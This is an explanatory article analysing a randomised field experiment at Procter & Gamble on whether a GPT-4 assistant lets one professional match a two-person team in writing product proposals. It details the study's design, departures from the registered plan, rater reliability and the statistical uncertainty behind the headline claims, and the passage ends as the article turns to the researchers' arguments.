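# The "Cybernetic Teammate" field experiment on generative AI and teamwork at Procter and Gamble

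## What did the study set out to test?

The "Cybernetic Teammate" experiment tested whether generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request, can supply some of what a human colleague contributes at work. Between May and July 2024, researchers from Harvard Business School, the Wharton School, ESSEC and Warwick Business School ran the experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), a consumer goods company. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The main finding, published in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), is that one person with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those of a two-person team without it.

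### Three reasons for teamwork

A company that puts two people on one piece of work pays two salaries and has to arrange meetings between them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues start from three reasons why firms use teams anyway, which they call the pillars of teamwork.

The study's first question was about performance. Several people can tackle harder problems than one, because they notice different things and correct each other. The research behind this claim includes Csaszar's 2012 work on mutual funds, which found that collective decisions contain fewer errors because they draw on a wider range of input.

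Teams also let people share expertise. A product needs several kinds of specialised knowledge at once, and different people hold them. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that as a field grows, each person masters a narrower part of it, so covering the whole field takes more people. He called this the "burden of knowledge".

The last pillar is social connection. People often enjoy working with others, and the company of colleagues can make them more motivated and persistent. Social connection is the broadest of the three ideas, but the researchers measured it the most narrowly, by asking participants before and after the task how enthusiastic, energetic, excited, anxious, frustrated or distressed they felt. The answers describe participants' mood on one working day and are weak evidence about trust or belonging, which take longer to form.

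Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked whether AI can provide the performance, expertise and social engagement that people normally get from a teammate. Earlier research had mostly treated AI as a tool for individuals, comparable to a spreadsheet or a calculator. The researchers thought generative AI might be different because it can hold an open-ended conversation, which is how teams do much of their work. They also argue that it can handle tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people otherwise pick up from each other.

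In an earlier laboratory study, however, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski found that team performance fell when AI joined, even on a task where the AI outperformed humans, because trust and coordination suffered. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article in the voice of one of the P&G researchers, presents the new experiment as a challenge to the view that such a decline is normal.

The study's central comparison is between an individual with AI and a team without it. If their proposals are equally good, the AI has made up for the absent colleague as far as a manager reading the proposals is concerned, but it may not have done what the colleague would have done. It could have improved the individual's proposal by speeding up the drafting, which would also help a team and has nothing to do with collaboration. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that their design cannot cleanly separate these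 two explanations.

The researchers also did not give the three pillars equal weight at the outset. Before collecting data, they preregistered the study by filing a plan with the American Economic Association's registry of trials, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. The plan focused on the quality of the work and on whether AI blurs the boundary between commercial and technical staff. It listed the social side as a variable of interest, with no clear prediction. The researchers became interested in the very best proposals later. The findings on emotions and top-rated proposals are therefore more exploratory than those on average quality.

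### Why "cybernetic"?

The name comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who set out the field of cybernetics in books published in 1948 and 1950. Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, the usual example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues take from Wiener the idea that a system that adjusts to the responses it receives can take part in joint work, unlike a machine that only repeats a fixed routine. A chat assistant loosely fits this description because it revises its draft when a user objects, for example, that the product would cost too much.

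The experiment did not test this property. Every participant with AI had the same kind of assistant, and nobody had a version that ignored feedback, so the results cannot show how much of any benefit came from the back-and-forth. "Cybernetic teammate" is best read as the researchers' interpretation of their results.

### Why Procter & Gamble wanted the study

P&G's reasons were practical. Its new products begin with very small teams that combine commercial and research and development (R&D) staff. One senior leader told the researchers that "better seeds lead to better trees." The teams' ideas enter a long process of selection and refinement, so a weak start hurts the company later.

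*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), the working-paper version of the study, reports that executives also described two obstacles. People from the two functions have difficulty finding a time to meet, and when they do meet, a cultural divide separates them. The second problem is well known in management research. Dougherty argued in 1992 that departments in large firms live in different "thought worlds", which makes it harder to develop new products. An assistant that could give a chemist a usable commercial view, or a marketer a usable technical one, would ease both problems.

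This explains why every team paired one commercial professional with one R&D professional, and why participants worked on real needs of their own business units. The company and the researchers spent about a year developing the experiment, and P&G offered it to staff as part of a training programme on generative AI. The company's stated aims did not include cutting the size of teams. In the journal article, the researchers describe P&G as "squarely focused" on the potential for top-quality solutions.

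### Terms needed to read the results

A **randomised field experiment** tests something in a real workplace and chooses at random who receives it. If P&G's staff had chosen whether to use AI, the keenest employees might have chosen it and written better proposals because they were keen, not because they used AI. Random assignment tends to spread keen employees evenly across the groups.

A **standard deviation (SD)** measures how widely scores spread around their mean, and the study states its effects in SDs. If proposals average 5 points with an SD of 1.5, a proposal rated 6.5 is one SD above the mean. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 SD higher than those without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average proposal to roughly the 64th percentile.

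A **p-value** is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true effect. Teams without AI outscored individuals without AI by 0.24 standard deviations, with a p-value below 0.05. If working in a pair made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in twenty. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is wrong.

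A **confidence interval** is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a standard error of 0.12 for the advantage of teams over individuals, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.48 SD. The benefit of a human teammate in this setting could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimate. This imprecision matters for the headline finding, which compares individuals with AI to teams without it.

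### Two versions of the study

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates economics papers before peer review, issued the working paper in April 2025. *Organization Science*, a journal published by INFORMS, received the manuscript on 3 June 2025, accepted it on 1 April 2026 after two rounds of revision, and put it online on 12 June 2026. The article appears at the front of volume 37, issue 4, which the economics research index RePEc dates to July 2026.

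Between the two versions, the researchers toned down many of their claims:

| Subject | Working paper (2025) | Journal article (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | Can AI "fill the role of humans in teamwork"? | Can AI "fill some of the roles of humans in teamwork"? |
| What the match between individuals with AI and teams means | "demonstrating" that AI can replicate certain benefits of collaboration | "suggesting" that it can |
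| Divisions between functions | AI "breaks down functional silos" | AI "helps bridge functional silos" |
| Benefits of human collaboration | AI "replicates many" of them | AI "reproduces some" of them |
| Consequence for companies | "compelling organizations to rethink" how they structure collaboration | "offering insights into" AI's effect on collaboration |

The central estimates are the same in both versions: 0.24 SD for teams without AI, 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for teams with AI. New evidence therefore did not force these changes; the researchers chose to draw weaker conclusions from the same numbers. Readers who know the study from 2025 coverage may have seen the stronger interpretation. The researchers did not soften every claim, however. In both abstracts they write that individuals with AI "matched" teams without it, and in the journal article's discussion they still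 describe AI as "acting as a genuine teammate".

In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task than individuals without it, and that teams with AI spent 12.7% less. In the journal article's results, they replaced the time savings with an analysis of each stage of the work, from writing first ideas to choosing one and developing it.

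The number of participants rose from 776 in the working paper to 791 in the journal article. Both figures exclude 35 people at the workshops who were not randomly assigned because they arrived late or were too senior. Including them, the totals were 811 and 826. The 15 additional participants completed the workshop but not all of the surveys. Four had worked in teams without AI and 11 in teams with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that leaving out these 15 does not affect the main results.

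Counting these 15 people adds participants but no proposals, because each individual or team submitted one proposal whether or not everyone filled in the survey afterwards. The 309 individuals and 241 teams in the journal article therefore submitted 550 proposals. The estimates did not change, which is consistent with the set of proposals staying the same. For judging the results on quality, the number of proposals is more informative than the number of participants, because the evaluators scored proposals.

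### Funding and interests

Four of the eleven authors work for P&G: Yi Han, Jeff Goldman, Hari Nair and Stew Taub. Goldman leads the company's global AI organisation, and Nair and Taub are vice presidents of R&D. Harvard Business School paid for part of the research. Between 2023 and 2025, P&G made gifts to the school to support its AI institute, formerly the Digital Data Design Institute. Four of the academic authors are affiliated with the institute, including its founding chair, Karim Lakhani, who was a paid consultant to P&G in 2021 and 2022.

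The researchers disclose the gifts and the consulting in both versions. In the journal article they add that they "maintained full intellectual independence throughout the study." Their account of who did what partly supports that statement. The P&G authors arranged access to the company and made the experiment there possible, while Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Charles Ayoubi and Lakhani led the analysis and writing. But all eleven authors contributed to revisions, and the former consultant was one of the three who led the analysis.

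None of this is unusual, since research inside a company can rarely happen without the company's help. But P&G does have a stake in the outcome because it was training its staff to use these tools, and its managers approved the procedure for evaluating proposals. The best protection against bias is that the evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or whether the writer had used AI.

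## How was the experiment run?

The experiment had a 2×2 design with four conditions: individual without AI (the control group), team without AI, individual with AI, and team with AI. This design let Dell'Acqua and colleagues measure the effects of AI and of a human colleague on the same task and scale.

### A day at the workshop

Participants in Europe and the Americas joined a one-day online workshop to learn about generative AI. According to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the researchers told them only that they would each get a "personalized version" of the workshop, not that other people were working under different conditions. Some participants without AI may still have been disappointed not to use it, and may have tried less hard. That would make AI look more useful than it is. However, participants without AI spent longer on the task than those with it, which is some evidence against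 low effort.

Everyone filled in a survey and attended a short refresher on the standard questions that P&G staff ask when they develop a product. Participants in the two AI conditions also had an hour of training on how to write prompts, the instructions a user types to the assistant. One of the researchers led the training and handed out a PDF of suggested prompts.

Each of the four business units supplied a problem it was working on at the time, together with market data. The working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reproduces all four problems with the brand names removed. One is "How to help consumers transition from product form X to Y". Another unit wanted to persuade people to try a type of product they had never used. A third wanted to make a brand's wide range as easy to shop for as a competitor's single product, and the fourth wanted to change how much of a product people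 used, for the sake of their health.

Participants in every condition had to write exactly five ideas, choose one and develop it into a proposal. A chat assistant can produce dozens of ideas in a minute, so this limit removed one of AI's more obvious advantages and made the conditions easier to compare. The proposal had five parts: a name, the recommended solution, the reasons for it, the critical work required, and the support or resources needed.

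Team members worked together over Microsoft Teams video calls, as P&G staff normally do. The researchers randomly chose one member of each team to share their screen and submit the proposal. In teams with AI, this person also operated the assistant, so the two colleagues shared one conversation with it. Teams might have worked differently if each member had had their own assistant. Whether the person sharing the screen came from R&D or the commercial side made no significant difference.

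Because the researchers paired people at random, most teammates barely knew each other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare them to "flash teams", groups of specialists who come together for a single project. The experiment therefore measured the value of working with a near-stranger from another department, and it provides little evidence about colleagues who have worked together for years.

Participants had a reason to do well, because the best proposals would go to the leaders of their business unit. The researchers picked the best proposals within each condition, so people without AI did not compete against people with it. After submitting, participants answered questions about their mood and whether they expected their proposal to rank in the top 10%.

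Participants without AI then received the AI training and repeated the task with the assistant. The main results leave out this second round, where any improvement could have come from practice rather than the AI.

### The assistant and its prompts

The GPT-4 assistant was a company chat interface that ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Participants at the July workshop had GPT-4o, a newer model. The researchers report consistent results across the workshops.

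They wrote the suggested prompts to start a conversation and draw out what participants already knew. Two of them show how differently the assistant could contribute:

- **General ideation.** The participant pasted in the business problem and asked for 20 short titles. The assistant then had to check whether the ideas were bold and different from each other, revise those that were not, and write a description of 40 to 80 words for each. This is an example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a task in written steps before it gives its final answer.
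- **Alternative structuring of the problem.** The assistant took the role of an innovation specialist and suggested three or four ways to look at the problem, such as root cause analysis. The participant picked one and worked through it with the assistant. The prompt told the assistant to analyse the problem and leave the solution to the participant.

Other prompts set up interviews with simulated customers or added odd constraints, such as making the product usable by an astronaut. One asked the assistant to select and rank the ten best ideas. The researchers have not published every prompt, because some draw on P&G's proprietary processes. Participants were free to ignore the suggested prompts, and most did.

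Only the participants with AI received an hour of training and a set of prompts built on established innovation methods. One prompt asked for ideas under each of P&G's five "vectors of superiority": product, packaging, brand communication, retail execution and value. Spending the training hour thinking about how to break down a product problem could improve a participant's proposal even if they never opened the assistant.

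The experiment measured the effect of AI and training together. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed another group that spent an hour on idea generation without AI. A company that plans to introduce such a tool may want the combined figure, but it probably overstates the effect of the software alone. The same caution applies to the headline comparison between individuals with AI and teams without it, because only the individuals had the extra hour.

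### What the researchers registered in advance

Ayoubi, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani (2024) set out the plan for the experiment in a public registry entry, *Generative AI & TeamWork*. The entry appeared on 13 May 2024 at 12:47 pm US Eastern time, the day of the first workshop. The timestamp doesn't establish that the plan was registered before the first proposal, but it was very probably registered before anyone had scored one. The researchers last updated the entry on 24 July, as the experiment was ending.

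The public registration entry lists the four conditions and gives the main outcomes as the participants' output and evaluations of it. It does not specify which score would count most, and the field for the smallest effect the study could detect is empty. Some parts of the registration are available only on request and may describe the analysis in more detail. Readers can use the public entry to check that the researchers ran the comparisons they had planned, but not whether they chose the measure of quality or the statistical model in advance.

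### Who ended up in each condition

The researchers randomised all but 35 of the 826 participants. Those 35 attended separate sessions, where latecomers worked alone without AI and people above the third of P&G's seniority bands worked alone with AI. Including these 35 people in the analysis does not change the results.

The researchers assigned the other 791 at random within eight groups, one for each combination of four business units (Baby Care, Feminine Care, Grooming and Oral Care) and two regions. Randomising within groups prevented one business unit from dominating a condition. Separating the regions also let teammates work in compatible time zones.

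The final numbers differ a great deal from the registered plan:

| Condition | Registered plan | Analysed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 30 people | 154 people | +124 |
| Individual with AI | 94 people | 155 people | +61 |
| Team without AI | 182 teams | 115 teams | −67 |
| Team with AI | 182 teams | 126 teams | −56 |

A rule for absences explains part of the shift. Ayoubi and colleagues planned that if one member of a team failed to appear, the other would work alone, with AI if the team had been assigned it and without AI otherwise. There were at least 124 more individuals without AI than planned, out of 154, and 61 more with AI, out of 155. Many of these extra individuals had probably been on a team at the start of the day. This is an inference from the totals, because the researchers do not report how many people switched from teams to working alone.

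Absences cannot explain the whole difference. A team that lost one member could supply only one extra individual, so the 67 missing teams without AI account for at most 67 of the 124 extra individuals, and at least 57 must have come from somewhere else. For the groups with AI, the same calculation leaves at least 5.

The researchers may have enrolled more people or changed the allocation for the later workshops. The registry summary lists only three sessions, on 13 to 15 May, but the experiment continued into July. The business units also changed between the registered plan and the published study, with Oral Care replacing Fabric Care.

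### Does the departure from the plan matter?

Moving people after random assignment can bias an experiment. If teammates had met in the morning and the weaker teams had then split up, the remaining teams would have been better than average. To guard against this, the researchers paired people at random and put them in contact only when both had turned up. Whether a participant's partner appeared was therefore unrelated to the participant's own ability or motivation. Absences also didn't change anyone's access to AI.

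Despite random pairing, individuals and teams had different mixes of the two professions. Each team needed one person from each profession, so the people left over came from whichever profession turned up more reliably. R&D staff made up about 60% of individuals, both with and without AI, and exactly 50% of team members. This does not affect comparisons between individuals with and without AI, or between teams with and without AI.

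The imbalance in R&D staff could affect comparisons between individuals and teams, but probably not by much. The distortion would equal the 10-percentage-point difference in the share of R&D staff multiplied by the difference in the quality of the two professions' work. If R&D staff working alone scored 0.3 SD higher than commercial staff, for example, the imbalance would raise the individuals' average by only 0.03 SD, compared with the 0.24 SD advantage of teams without AI.

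The researchers do not discuss a second imbalance. Their table of participants' characteristics compares people with and without AI, separately for individuals and teams, but it does not compare individuals with team members. Averages calculated from that table show that individuals had worked at P&G for about 12.1 years and team members for 10.3. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand experiments. Individuals were also more likely to have access to ChatGPT at work (81% compared with 73%).

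The different mix of professions cannot explain the gap in years of service, because R&D staff would need to have served about 18 years longer than commercial staff for it to do so. The extra individuals may have come mainly from workshops or business units with longer-serving employees.

The researchers' fullest statistical model adjusts for business unit, day, years at the company and earlier use of AI, but they don't list profession as a control. With these adjustments, the advantage over the control group rises from 0.24 to 0.31 SD for teams without AI and stays at 0.37 SD for individuals with AI. If the imbalance had any effect, it made teams without AI look slightly weaker than they were.

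The change in group sizes had a larger effect on precision, and the individuals added beyond the plan made the study's best-known comparison possible. When scores have an SD of 1, the standard error of the difference between two group averages is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of proposals in each group. With the planned 30 individuals and 182 teams without AI, the standard error would have been about 0.20. A team advantage of 0.24 SD would then have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.63, too wide to show that teams did better than individuals. With the actual 154 individuals and 115 teams, the formula gives 0.12, which matches the standard error the researchers report.

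The loss of 123 teams made the comparison between teams with and without AI less precise, raising its standard error from about 0.10 to 0.13. Ayoubi and colleagues had singled out this comparison as crucial and planned their largest groups for it.

### The statistical model

The researchers compared the conditions with a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other factors constant. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the equation is:

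Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁TeamNoAIᵢ + β₂AloneAIᵢ + β₃TeamAIᵢ + γControlsᵢ + δFEᵢ + εᵢ

The terms have the following meanings:

- **Yᵢ** is the outcome for proposal i, usually its quality score.
- **β₀** is the baseline, the expected outcome for an individual without AI. In the simplest version of the model it equals zero, because the scores are distances from the control group's mean.
- **TeamNoAIᵢ, AloneAIᵢ and TeamAIᵢ** mark the condition. Each equals 1 if the proposal came from that condition and 0 if it did not. For an individual without AI, all three are 0.
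- **β₁, β₂ and β₃** are the differences between each condition and the control group (0.24, 0.37 and 0.39 SD for quality).
- **Controlsᵢ** stands for seniority, years at the company, gender and earlier use of AI, and γ for their estimated effects. For a team, the researchers used the average of its two members.
- **FEᵢ** stands for "fixed effects", which give every business unit and every day its own baseline, and δ for the size of those baselines. They matter because each unit had a different problem, and some problems may be easier to write a good proposal for. The baselines for each day also absorb general differences between the May and July workshops.
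- **εᵢ** covers everything else that affects a score, such as the writer's talent or a strict evaluator.

The model has a separate term for teams with AI, so the estimated benefit of having both AI and a teammate need not equal the sum of their separate benefits. The headline comparison, between individuals with AI and teams without it, is the difference between β₂ and β₁, which has its own margin of error.

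The researchers estimated the model first with the conditions only, then with fixed effects added, and then with the controls as well. They used robust standard errors, which remain valid when scores vary more in some conditions than in others. They also recalculated the standard errors assuming that scores within each of the eight randomisation groups are related, using a method suited to small numbers of groups. Their conclusions stayed the same.

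### Who scored the proposals?

Under the registered plan, workers trained by P&G's business unit leaders would score the proposals, the leaders would choose the best, and AI-generated scores would complement both.

The scores in the published results came from a different group. In an appendix to the working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the researchers describe the 22 evaluators as MBA or engineering students and recent graduates from top business and engineering schools. The main text of both versions calls them experts.

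These evaluators could judge whether a proposal was clear, original and commercially sensible, but they were less likely than P&G staff to know whether the company had already tried an idea or whether a new formula would work. They also had less reason to favour particular colleagues or business units. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post also called *The Cybernetic Teammate* that P&G had no control over the results or data.

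The evaluators worked without a time limit. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 on overall quality, novelty, impact, business potential and feasibility. They also rated how technical it was from 1 to 7. The main results use overall quality, but the researchers found the same pattern when they combined the other four 1-to-10 ratings into one index.

Feasibility was the only separate rating with no significant differences between conditions, so the evaluators found proposals made with AI neither clearly more nor clearly less practical. This result is relevant to a criticism from The Decoder, a technology news site, which argued that chatbot users mainly produce words and may lack the skills to check them. A marketer, for instance, may be unable to judge a technical suggestion. However, the evaluators only read the proposals, and the researchers could not observe whether P&G later developed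 any of them, so the ratings cannot show whether the ideas would have worked.

The 22 evaluators made 1,595 ratings of the 550 proposals, an average of 2.9 per proposal. The main text of both versions gives the average as "more than three", which does not match these totals.

### How reliable were the scores?

Evaluators often disagree about new product ideas, so the researchers checked how consistent the ratings were. One measure they used was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals. The total variance was 3.93, of which 1.77 came from differences between proposals, 0.51 from differences in how strict the evaluators were, and 1.64 from unexplained disagreement. The ICC was therefore 1.77/3.93, or 0.45. For comparison, Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite Seeber and colleagues, who found values between 0.11 and 0.55 for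 evaluations of grant applications.

The researchers also report a correlation of only 0.198 between evaluators' scores, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. A correlation isn't affected by how strict each evaluator is, so it should be higher than the ICC. The variance figures imply a correlation of about 0.52, or 1.77 / (1.77 + 1.64).

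The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. Any two evaluators probably rated only a few of the same proposals, which would make correlations between pairs erratic. Another possibility is that the ICC describes the reliability of the average of about three ratings. A single rating would then have a reliability of about 0.22, close to the reported correlation. However, the variance figures give a reliability of 0.45 for a single rating, which makes this explanation less likely.

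Averaging several ratings makes a score more reliable, because some of the evaluators' errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The results depend heavily on which of the two figures is right:

| Ratings per proposal | If one rating has reliability 0.452 | If one rating has reliability 0.198 |
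|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

With about three ratings per proposal, between 43% and 71% of the variation in the final scores reflects real differences in quality. If the lower figure is right, reaching 71% would have taken about ten ratings per proposal. A manager could not safely use such scores to pick the single best of 550 proposals. Findings about the top 10% are also less reliable than findings about averages, because ratings that are high by chance can push an ordinary proposal into the top group.

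Random errors distort comparisons between conditions less. The evaluators did not know who had used AI, so a careless or generous rating was about as likely to help one condition as another. With more than a hundred proposals per condition, most of these errors cancel out. The remaining error widens the confidence intervals but does not bias the estimates.

Unreliable ratings also make effects stated in SDs look smaller. The spread of the scores includes disagreement between evaluators, so one SD of scores is larger than one SD of true quality. Dividing an effect by the square root of the reliability corrects for this. The 0.37 SD advantage of individuals with AI becomes 0.44 if the reliability is 0.71, and 0.57 if it is 0.43. The correction widens the confidence interval by the same proportion, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence for the effect.

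Averaging the evaluators' scores would not remove a preference for long, fluent text if most of them shared it, and the proposals written with AI were much longer. The evaluators did not know which condition each proposal came from, but some may have recognised a chatbot's style.

The researchers found no link between length and quality among proposals written without AI, and adjusting for typing errors barely changed the results. They also reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with AI-generated scores, but this is a weaker check because a language model may give higher scores to the kind of prose that language models write. The researchers first planned to have trained P&G staff score the proposals, which would have been a better test of whether the proposals were useful to the company.

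## Did one person with AI match a team of two?

On average, the evaluators rated proposals by individuals with AI slightly higher than proposals by teams without AI, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. *The Cybernetic Teammate* uses "matched" in this sense, which is weaker than saying the two were equally good.

The table shows how far each condition scored above individuals without AI. The researchers report the effects and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

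| Condition | Advantage in quality score | 95% confidence interval | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without AI | 0.245 SD | 0.01 to 0.48 | about 6.3% |
| Individual with AI | 0.373 SD | 0.17 to 0.58 | about 9.6% |
| Team with AI | 0.392 SD | 0.15 to 0.63 | about 10.2% |

These differences are modest on the evaluators' scale. The variance figures in the working paper imply that one standard deviation of the final scores is roughly 1.6 points out of 10, so teams without AI scored about 0.4 points above the control group, and both groups with AI scored about 0.6 points above it.

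The four conditions together account for only about 2% of the variation in quality scores, and adding business unit and workshop day to the model does not raise that share. Most of the variation comes from differences between the people who wrote the proposals and from disagreement between evaluators.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that a modest gain can be worth a lot to a company like P&G. Purely as an illustration of scale, they estimate that a workshop for about 800 professionals costs more than a million dollars, and that a slightly better chance of finding a high-impact product could add hundreds of millions in expected revenue.

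### What does "matched" mean?

The headline claim compares individuals with AI to teams without it, but the results table compares each group only with the control group. Individuals with AI scored 0.373 SD above the control group and teams without AI scored 0.245 SD above it, a difference of 0.128 SD in favour of individuals with AI.

Its margin of error takes another step. Both published standard errors include the uncertainty in the control group's average, which plays no part in this comparison. The table gives the standard error of that average as 0.081, so it is possible to remove it:

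- Variance of the average for teams without AI: 0.120² − 0.081² = 0.0078
- Variance of the average for individuals with AI: 0.106² − 0.081² = 0.0047
- Standard error of the gap: √(0.0078 + 0.0047) = 0.112
- 95% confidence interval: 0.128 ± 1.96 × 0.112, or about −0.09 to 0.35 SD

These figures are derived from the table, and the researchers do not report them. As a check, the same method gives a p-value of 0.25 for the comparison between teams with and without AI, close to the 0.242 they report.

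The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The interval also includes both a small disadvantage for individuals with AI and an advantage larger than the benefit of having a teammate. "Not significantly different" means the experiment did not detect a difference between the two groups. A very small experiment would almost always produce that result, even if the groups were very different.

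To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers normally decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the true difference lies within that margin. The usual test uses a 90% confidence interval, which here runs from about −0.06 to 0.31 SD. The P&G results would therefore establish equivalence only if a difference of 0.31 SD counted as negligible. That margin is too large to be sensible, because the entire advantage of teams over individuals was 0.245 SD.

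*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, makes a more direct comparison of this kind, between consultants using ChatGPT and expert data scientists. It rejects the hypothesis that the consultants did as well as the experts. The P&G researchers could not reject the hypothesis that one person with AI did as well as a team of two, but that does not show that their performance was equal.

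The evidence against a large shortfall is stronger. At the lower end of the 95% interval, individuals with AI would score 0.09 SD below teams without it, or about 0.15 points on the 10-point scale. A manager could reasonably conclude that individuals with AI did about as well as teams without AI, and possibly better.

Even this conclusion depends somewhat on the statistical model. With all the controls, the advantage of teams without AI grows to 0.31 SD and the gap shrinks to 0.063. The table doesn't give enough information to calculate the exact interval for the adjusted gap. If the interval is about as wide as before, it would run from roughly −0.16 to 0.28. At the low end, individuals with AI would be missing about half of what a teammate adds.

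The researchers also note that the two groups' scores have very similar distributions. The standard errors support this, since they imply a spread of about 0.85 SD for individuals with AI and 0.95 SD for teams without it. This similarity makes a large difference in quality less likely, but it does not narrow the interval around the difference between the averages.

Accounts of the experiment often leave out this uncertainty. Mollick wrote in his blog post that individuals with AI performed "just as well" as teams without it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, a paper from November 2026, states that they "matched unaided teams". The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, went further, writing in *The Surprising Benefits of Cooperative AI* that individuals with AI "outperformed" teams without it. They did do better on average, but a gap this large would appear about one time in four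 if there were no true difference.

### Did AI make teams better?

Teams with AI had the highest average score, but the study does not establish that AI improved teams' average quality. They scored 0.147 SD above teams without AI (p = 0.242). The 95% interval, derived as before, runs from about −0.10 to 0.40 SD. AI could have helped teams as much as it helped individuals, or made the teams' proposals slightly worse.

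The experiment had too few teams to reliably detect a benefit of 0.147 SD. If the true benefit were that size, comparing 115 teams without AI to 126 with it would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Raising that chance to the usual target of 80% would have required about 700 teams in each condition. The registered plan of 182 teams in each would also have fallen well short.

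The effect of AI was statistically significant for individuals but not for teams. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the results don't show whether AI helped people working alone more than it helped teams. Averaging the two effects gives a better estimate of AI's overall effect, about 0.26 SD with an interval from 0.10 to 0.42. This is good evidence that access to AI, together with the hour of training, raised quality scores.

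The same calculation for a human teammate shows that this experiment has weaker evidence for the benefit of a teammate than for the benefit of AI. A teammate added 0.245 SD without AI and 0.019 SD with it (interval about −0.20 to 0.24). The average of the two effects is 0.13 SD (interval −0.03 to 0.29). Pairs who already knew each other might have shown a larger benefit.

Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains of underpowered experiments, little preregistration and data that others cannot check. He reports that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read make their data openly available. He is criticizing the field in general, and the P&G study avoids part of the criticism because the researchers registered a plan. But the comparison between teams is underpowered, and the registry entry by Ayoubi and colleagues, last updated in July 2024, lists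 no public data. Without the individual scores, outsiders have to rely on calculations from the published tables.

### Did AI replace a colleague's contribution?

If AI only helped people write faster or more clearly, it should help teams as well as individuals. If it also did some of what a colleague does, it should help individuals more, because teams already have a colleague. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use this reasoning to divide the 0.373 SD gain for individuals into two parts:

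- **Help that teams also receive.** AI raised teams' scores by 0.147 SD, which is 39% of 0.373. The researchers attribute roughly this share to AI improving the non-collaborative parts of the work.
- **Help that only individuals receive.** The remaining 0.226 SD is 61% of 0.373. They link roughly this share to AI doing things that a human teammate would otherwise do.

The 0.226 is the interaction between the two treatments with its sign reversed. An interaction is the combined effect of two treatments minus the sum of their separate effects. If the benefits of AI and a teammate had added up, teams with AI would have scored 0.373 + 0.245 = 0.618 SD above the control group. They scored 0.392 SD above it, so the interaction is 0.392 − 0.618 = −0.226.

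An interaction is calculated from the averages of all four groups, so its estimate includes the uncertainty in each of them. Its standard error, derived from the same table, is about 0.166, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.55 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, so the true interaction could be zero. In that case, AI would help teams as much as it helps individuals, and by the researchers' own reasoning none of the gain would come from replacing a colleague.

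An interval for the share that allows for error in both the 0.226 and the 0.373 runs from about −44% to 129%. A meaningful share of the gain must fall between 0% and 100%, so the data are compatible with every possible split. The estimate is 63% when the researchers add fixed effects to the model and 58% with all the controls, so it depends little on the choice of model, but it remains just as imprecise.

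More data would not fully solve the problem, because a negative interaction can have causes other than AI replacing a colleague. AI does replace a colleague when, for example, both would notice that a proposal ignores the cost of new packaging, since only one of them needs to point it out. But teams in this experiment also had to share one screen and one conversation with the assistant. If that made the assistant harder to use, teams would gain less from AI even if it replaced nothing a colleague does.

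Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer diminishing returns as another possible explanation: the first teammate, human or AI, would add a lot and the next would add less. Earlier research on team size found that extra members bring knowledge but also make coordination harder and weaken each person's sense of responsibility. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that the incremental differences between conditions are not statistically significant.

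"The Cybernetic Teammate" is also cautious about the 60/40 split, calling the comparison "indicative rather than causal" because individuals and teams use AI in different ways. It still concludes that a meaningful part of AI's value to people working alone comes from partly reproducing the benefits of teamwork. The experiment is compatible with that conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak.

### Did the evaluators reward polish?

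Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it. Individuals without AI averaged 381 words and teams without AI about 412, while individuals with AI averaged about 886 and teams with AI about 925. The four experimental conditions explain about 32% of the variation in length but 2% of the variation in quality.

A preference for long, fluent text would matter most in the headline comparison, because proposals by individuals with AI were about 474 words longer than those by teams without AI. Even a small bonus for such text, of 0.128 SD or about a fifth of a point out of 10, would account for the individuals' entire lead over teams. A bonus of about 0.6 points would account for the whole gain from AI.

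Dell'Acqua and colleagues give three reasons to think that the ideas themselves were better.

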